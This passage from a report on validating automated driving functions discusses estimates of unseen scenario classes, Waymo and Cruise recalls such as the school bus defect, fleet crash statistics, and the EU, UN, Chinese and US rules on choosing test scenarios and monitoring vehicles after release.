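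The estimate also depends on the class definitions. Narrower definitions produce more classes that occur only once, and a program that assigns every recording to an existing class will never report a new one. If no tag records road spray, a cut-in with spray counts as an ordinary cut-in, so the estimate doesn't include unrecognized hazards within known classes.

Ecologists use related estimators for species not yet observed, but driving research appears to have made little use of them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the method to machine learning on sensor devices and notes that few people have connected it with the risk of deploying such systems. It also considers classes with too few examples, as well as those with none. By the same reasoning as above, the combined probability of all classes seen at most once is about (*N₁* + 2*N₂*)/*N*, where *N₂* is the number of classes seen twice.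 With 12 classes seen once and 8 seen twice, this is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. This figure is more useful than the estimate for unseen classes alone if developers want at least two examples of a class before they trust a result.

### The school bus recall

Regulators' files can help show whether field failures come from unknown scenario classes. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It had written its software to stop for such buses and had included features that kept the car from blocking them and other priority vehicles.

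On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a software version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The new version sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo reported this to the American vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

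The version reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that had stopped for a bus and then driven around it near students who were getting off. Since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such events, and the company updated the software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

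The fleet drove two million miles a week, or about 17 million miles from mid-September to the last of these citations. That is 1.4 million miles per citation, so a million-mile road test would have had an even chance of producing no citations. But citations undercount the failures. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Topka (2025) mentions 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district alone.

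The stopped school bus was a known scenario class. Anyone who derives scenarios from traffic law would include it, and the software had a rule for it. Waymo had apparently not foreseen how the new predictions would interact with the older feature for making way. A simulated school bus test, repeated for every software version, could have exposed the failure before release, but only if some of the concrete scenarios placed the car where the software would classify it as an obstruction. The case strongly supports repeating tests of known classes after every change, but it is weak evidence about unknown classes.

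The correction did not end the violations. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the American accident investigation board NTSB, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus, as did five other vehicles during the same stop. A scenario class that describes only the road and the traffic would leave out this failure, because the assistant's answer was part of the chain of events.

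In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's correction was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the fleet, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them.

### Other failures in regulators' files

The towed pickup in Phoenix is closer to a truly unknown scenario. Waymo's software predicted the wrong path for the pickup, which was neither aligned with the tow truck nor following in its track. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare. But a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes after the first, because every car in the fleet ran software with the same weakness. Neither collision injured anyone. The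 two collisions were not independent, but the Good-Turing estimator would have counted the scenario class as seen twice.

Two months earlier, a human-driven car in San Francisco had struck a pedestrian and thrown them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit the pedestrian. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward. Cruise then searched its old driving data and ran simulations to find out when this could happen again, which took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). A catalogue might well include secondary collisions, as the French lists do, but omit a person lying in front of the car afterwards.

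Most of the other cases involve familiar things. Waymo cars hit chains and gates 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on it when the regulator began to ask about it. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its service that same day in places where such flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

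The roadworks cases are the most relevant to a motorway function. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A single "roadworks" class would therefore have included at least two types of failure, and correcting the response to closed ramps did not stop cars from driving between cones.

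| Situation | Was the class known? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Yes | A new prediction method conflicted with an older feature |
| Pickup towed at an angle | Probably not | Prediction of its path |
| Pedestrian thrown into the car's path | Perhaps, but not in this form | Classification of the collision |
| Chains and gates | Yes | Detection or response |
| Flooded road | Yes | Response to water that the car had detected |
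| Freeway roadworks | Yes | Recognition or priorities |

Four of the six classes were known, but these recalls are not a fair sample of all failures. A company can file a recall only once it has found a defect it can describe, and repeated failures in a familiar class are easier to notice than a single strange event. The files show that adding classes to a catalogue would not have prevented most of these failures, though denser testing within the classes or a better response to what the car had already detected might have prevented them.

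### What a large fleet can show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its own analysis, which counts crashes regardless of fault, found that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas.

Independent research reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) puts the driverless distance in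 the study at 50 million miles, which at Waymo's rate means about 64 crashes. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60 and 76 per cent.

The average also hides differences between cities. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, while in Austin the driverless cars crashed slightly more often than people, though the sample was small. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the data come only from mapped urban roads. The roadworks recall shows that some cars have since used freeways too, but the figures are still poor evidence of how safe a privately owned car would be at 130 km/h.

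Betschinske and colleagues distinguish a system's macroscopic risk, its average risk to society, from its microscopic risk in a single scenario. Crash statistics measure the macroscopic risk. The school bus defect put children in danger but caused no collision, so it did not appear in those statistics. A fleet's operators can find such a defect only by monitoring behaviour within each scenario class as well as counting crashes.

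Fleet size matters most for rare events. When Waymo was driving over four million miles a week, a scenario that occurs once in ten million miles would have occurred about every two and a half weeks. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day at an average of 20 mph would need 20 months to encounter it once. At the same average speed, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 14 million hours, less than half of the 30 million event-free hours needed to prove a limit of one death per ten million hours. The software also changed many times over those miles.

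Collecting this evidence exposes the public to hazards that have not yet been found. The school bus defect was on the road for about two months, and a test that found it before release would have prevented that exposure.

Waymo owns its cars and can examine their recordings freely. The manufacturer of the Level 3 motorway function sells its cars, so it has to decide before release which events the cars will record and send back. If only hard braking triggers a recording, the manufacturer will learn about phantom objects in spray but not about cut-ins in which the function never reacted and the driver steered clear. To capture those, the cars must also record takeovers by steering.

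## What do regulators require of the scenario set?

Most regulators leave the choice of scenarios to the manufacturer, who has to derive them from the function's ODD, explain the selection and show that the tests cover the ODD. Only a few rules list scenarios that every manufacturer must run. An approval authority therefore has to judge whether the manufacturer's own scenario classes, coverage figures and risk estimates are good enough.

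### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

ISO 21448 is voluntary, but laws can refer to it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers functions like the motorway example, requires the assessors who examine a manufacturer's safety work to be competent in both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A manufacturer may organise its analysis differently from ISO 21448, but then has to explain it to assessors who expect triggering conditions, acceptance criteria and validation targets. German law accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as the state of the art, which is a strong reason to follow the standard even where other methods would do.

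The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires "operational safety", the EU's term for SOTIF. It defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, from disturbances such as fog or rain, and from foreseeable misuse. This definition covers a missed detection in spray. The regulation also specifies when a risk is unreasonable, which ISO leaves to developers. A risk is unreasonable if the overall level is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD, a criterion close to the GAMAB principle. Read literally, "overall" would let a function make up for a weakness in spray by driving better on dry roads.

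### Deriving scenarios from the ODD in the EU

Regulation 2022/1426 does not apply to the motorway function. It covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: driving in a predefined area, driving between fixed hubs, and valet parking. For automated vehicles that still need a driver, it refers to UN Regulation No. 157. It is still worth knowing, because an appendix sets out an order for deriving scenarios, which the European Commission divides into these steps:

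1. Analyse the ODD.
2. Identify the objects and events in it, and what the system must be able to do about each. This gives the nominal scenarios.
3. Add critical scenarios.
4. Add failure scenarios.
5. Make the assumptions that turn logical scenarios into concrete ones.

For the motorway function, the first step would list three-lane roads, rain and darkness. The second would add a car that crosses the lane marking from the left, and the function's ability to restore the following distance without harsh braking. A car cutting in very closely in spray would be a critical scenario, and a camera losing power during a cut-in would be a failure scenario. In the last step, the developers would set the speeds and gaps.

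The Commission's definition of a critical scenario covers both edge cases, which are unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, and situations that expose a weakness of the system, such as low sun that glares into a camera. Low sun is not rare, and whether it causes trouble depends on the sensors. Two manufacturers with the same ODD can therefore correctly list different critical scenarios.

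The application for approval must contain the acceptance criteria, the selection of nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and the test methods and tools. The regulation also includes its own traffic scenarios, which *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* found insufficient in places.

### A fixed list for automated parking

The EU has since added a list of tests for valet parking. Under the original scheme, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year across the Union. The European Commission lifted this limit first for parking systems because, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), they are now ready for large-scale production. In return, it added technical requirements, which took effect in March 2026.

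The speed limit is 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower one where the parking area requires it. The system must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. This is stricter than the rule for motorway functions, which must avoid only foreseeable and preventable collisions. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 5.8 metres to stop from 30 km/h, not counting any delay before braking, so it will have to drive much more slowly past a row of parked vans that could hide a pedestrian.

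The test scenarios include handing the car over, collecting it, overriding the system, giving way at junctions, and reacting to objects beside and in front of the car. In one test, the tester places an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just after the start of a ramp. The manufacturer selects the scenarios relevant to its ODD. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios within the ODD.

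Even this list depends partly on the manufacturer, which specifies the object in the path. This "smallest relevant object" is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that cannot detect a crawling child could therefore pass a test that uses a taller dummy. The general duty to avoid all collisions still applies, and an alert authority could add scenarios, but the listed test alone would not reveal the weakness.

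### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, under which authorities approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members incorporate such rules into their own law. *ADS* (2026), from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists twelve votes for the global regulation, including votes from China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three countries abstained.

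Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. It covers Level 3 systems as well as driverless ones, so it will matter for the motorway function.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). For example, the manufacturer might claim that the function brakes late in no more than one of four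 million cut-ins. It would support this with the simulated runs, the track tests that validate the simulator, and the traffic data behind the choice of speeds and gaps.

The regulation distinguishes nominal, critical and failure situations, but draws the lines differently from the EU. A situation is critical if it requires prompt action to avoid or mitigate a crash, however common it is. The cut-in class therefore includes all three. A car that moves in 60 metres ahead creates a nominal situation, and one that moves in 10 metres ahead and brakes creates a critical one. Either becomes a failure situation if a fault, such as a failed sensor or computer, leaves the function unable to drive safely. Since ISO 21448 covers the first two and ISO 26262 the third, the safety case has to combine work under both standards.

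Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions on scenarios. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the quoted wording is clear:

| Paragraph | Requirement | Example for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3.2.13 | The manufacturer describes how it identifies and generates scenarios, using data, expert knowledge and random methods | Recorded cut-ins, a hazard analysis and random draws of speed and gap |
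| 7.3.2.14 | It describes how it selects scenarios, including those that call for a fallback, and how it explores the parameter ranges | A cut-in just as rain becomes too heavy for the function |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | It states the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim of reasonable ODD coverage | Every pair of conditions tested, with no hole in the gaps wider than 5 metres |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | The assessor checks whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case | Dry cut-ins in simulation, spray on the track |
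| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | The assessor checks the tests for coverage, consistency and relevance | Whether the simulator models spray at all |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | The safety case counts as robust only if the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries | What the function does when snow begins |

Foretellix numbers the first paragraph 5.3.2.13, which appears to be its number in the global regulation. Section numbers there are two lower than in Regulation No. 185, according to corrections listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

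An annex adds that manufacturers can measure coverage by the scenarios they test and by the abilities the system demonstrates in them. Another annex lists road user behaviours for manufacturers to consider, and describes animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists. Experts in the WP.29 working party that oversees the drafting group noted this level of detail in May 2026, when the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to explore the proposal further at the drafting group's July session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The scenario set for a motorway function should include a deer on the carriageway whether or not animals count as road users.

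These provisions require a manufacturer to have a coverage metric and a target, but none sets a number for the target. "Reasonable" coverage could mean every pair of conditions or every class. The passages Foretellix quotes do not support its further conclusion that miles driven are not evidence, since road testing remains one of the three kinds of test. Distance is also still the most direct evidence about scenarios that nobody has listed.

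The required level of safety leaves similar freedom. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver. UN Regulation No. 157 contains formulas for such a driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that the United Kingdom proposed for the new regulation. Manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard, either by comparison with a model driver or by judging the system's behaviour. Two manufacturers could then judge the same tight cut-in differently, one as unpreventable and the other as a failure.

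### Tests chosen by the authority

Regulation No. 185 provides for confirmatory tests, which the authority or its technical service uses to check the safety case rather than relying on the manufacturer's results alone. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on how assessors should choose these tests. Assessors would base the scenarios on the function, its ODD and the manufacturer's own scenarios, and could also draw on the system description and the claims in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they could run the tests in simulation, within the simulator's limits, and place them inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it.

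SAE International's proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would go further by letting an assessor name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges or surroundings of scenarios the manufacturer has already run. For example, if every cut-in test in rain used a gap above 30 metres, the assessor could ask for one at 15 metres.

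Confirmatory tests are much better at exposing an unrepresentative selection of scenarios than at measuring risk. Suppose a manufacturer has tuned its function to the cut-ins it tested, and the function fails in 30 per cent of the others. If the assessor chooses ten of those others at random, there is a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the function fails in only 1 per cent of cut-ins, the chance is about 10 per cent, although that failure rate would make it far too dangerous to sell. The evidence about rare failures therefore has to come from the manufacturer.

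### The guidance document of November 2026

Because the regulation leaves so much open, its drafters have written a guidance and interpretation document. The 13 November 2026 version went to the WP.29 session later that month for consideration only. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. The first applicants may therefore have to work with a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft from May states that it introduces no new obligations.

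The drafting papers are more specific about coverage than the regulation is. The European Commission proposed that assessors consider four items and how they depend on one another: the operational environment, the abilities the system needs, the types of scenario, and compliance with traffic rules. A footnote, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), adds that no single item can robustly document coverage. This would rule out a safety case that reports only 100 per cent coverage of ODD values, for instance, or one that tests every kind of cut-in but never checks whether the function keeps to a temporary speed limit.

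A second proposal from the Commission moved in the other direction. It encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and how they justify the total number, but it deleted earlier references to statistical methods for assessing sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The deletion makes the text easier to apply to very different systems, but it also removes a useful prompt for manufacturers to explain what failure rate their results can exclude, which they should have to do. For example, 10,000 successful cut-ins exclude only failure rates above about one in 3,300 at 95 per cent confidence.

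### Monitoring and reporting after release

Both the EU and UN rules still apply after approval, much like Clause 13 of ISO 21448. The EU distinguishes between monitoring, in which the manufacturer collects evidence of how its vehicles perform, and reporting, in which it passes evidence to the authority. The UN rules require both, and vehicles must carry a data recorder for automated driving. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers would use common templates and thresholds for the "critical occurrences" they must report.

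The choice of thresholds determines which failures an authority learns about. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of possible indicators to the drafting group. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes, and leading indicators count precursors such as near misses. The study used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large set of recordings of ordinary drivers, to measure how well each indicator separates crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the car ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

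These scores are good, but crashes are so much rarer than normal driving that even a good indicator will mostly flag harmless moments. Both indicators also depend on correct measurements of the other car, so they would miss a cut-in that spray hides from the function's own sensors.

### China and the United States

China turned the global regulation into binding national law within weeks. It published the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, covering passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry intended to build on the global text with more detailed technical requirements, and to strengthen user training and information to prevent misuse.

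According to GlobalAutoRegs, China requires a Level 3 system to bring the car to a safe condition if the driver does not take over, and to be capable of changing lanes to do so. The example motorway function never changes lanes, so its developers could leave out half of the 24 traffic classes in ISO 34502. To sell it in China, they would have to add lane changes and restore those classes, at least for the case in which the driver does not respond to a takeover request.

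The United States voted for the global regulation but has not adopted it into federal law. Under the 1998 agreement, a member is expected to start a process for incorporating a new regulation in whole or in part. If it decides it cannot, it only has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves the scenario set before release.

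NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, validation methods, emergency responders and roadworks. Driverless taxis have had problems with the last two in American cities. Incident reporting, however, is compulsory. In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting reports on automated driving and Level 2 systems for three more years, with fewer requirements and more emphasis on safety-critical information. American oversight therefore relies mostly on these reports, investigations and recalls after release.

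For the manufacturer of the motorway function, the position at the start of December 2026 is as follows:

| Market | Main rule | Who chooses the scenarios | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | UN Regulation No. 157 | The regulation describes some, including the cut-in; the manufacturer adds others | Now |
| Members of the 1958 agreement that apply it | UN Regulation No. 185 | The manufacturer, subject to assessment and confirmatory tests | From the end of January 2027, unless too many members object |
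| China | GB 44721-2026 | The rules build on the global regulation, with more detail | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |
| United States | Voluntary federal guidance | The manufacturer | Under revision |

### Safety cases or fixed tests

The main dispute is whether manufacturers should justify their own scenarios or run tests fixed by the regulator. Supporters of the safety case point out that automated systems differ too much for one list. The missed detections in spray came from a particular combination of camera, detector and wet windscreen, which a general list would be unlikely to include. Fixed tests also become outdated. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), many American vehicle standards specify tests and hardware suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the global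 regulation's emphasis on performance for a similar reason, and the industry's associations welcomed its flexibility.

The drawback is that results become hard to compare. The 36 tests described earlier cover 100 per cent of all pairs of conditions but less than 3 per cent of the classes. One manufacturer could report the first figure and another the second for the same tests, and both would have a metric and a target. An authority with few specialists may find it hard to challenge either. Under the 1958 agreement, other countries recognise an authority's approval even if it asked few questions.

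Fixed tests make results comparable because every manufacturer faces the same task, but they also let manufacturers know that task in advance. A manufacturer can tune its parking system to the listed locations on ramps and behind curves, and the test result will then overstate how well the system handles an object two metres further on. This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers naturally work on the scenarios that decide the approval.

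The two approaches work better together than alone. A short public list gives a common minimum, the safety case covers the weaknesses of the particular system, and variations that the manufacturer cannot predict discourage tuning the system to the tests. The parking rules come closest to this combination, since they have a list, a manufacturer's safety concept and an authority that can add scenarios. Regulation No. 185 has a safety case and, through its confirmatory tests, some of the unpredictable variation, but not much of a public list.

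The regulation's assessment rules may still change. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It asked whether the drafters should keep, align, simplify or remove section 8. That section contains the confirmatory tests and the check on combined coverage, so removing it without a replacement would leave the manufacturer's own account largely unchecked.

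Japan has asked the drafting group to consider whether end-to-end learned driving systems need their own requirements, because it is difficult to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers manage AI through audited processes aligned with ISO 21448 and other standards, so that each model update would not need a new approval. In light of Waymo's school bus recall, authorities that do not re-approve each update should at least require the manufacturer to repeat the tests of known scenario classes.

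The drafting group expects at least two further rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September 2026, the group's parent body set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. If authorities shared the scenarios in which approved functions had failed, assessors could apply them to every later applicant, and the common minimum would grow as experience on the road accumulated.
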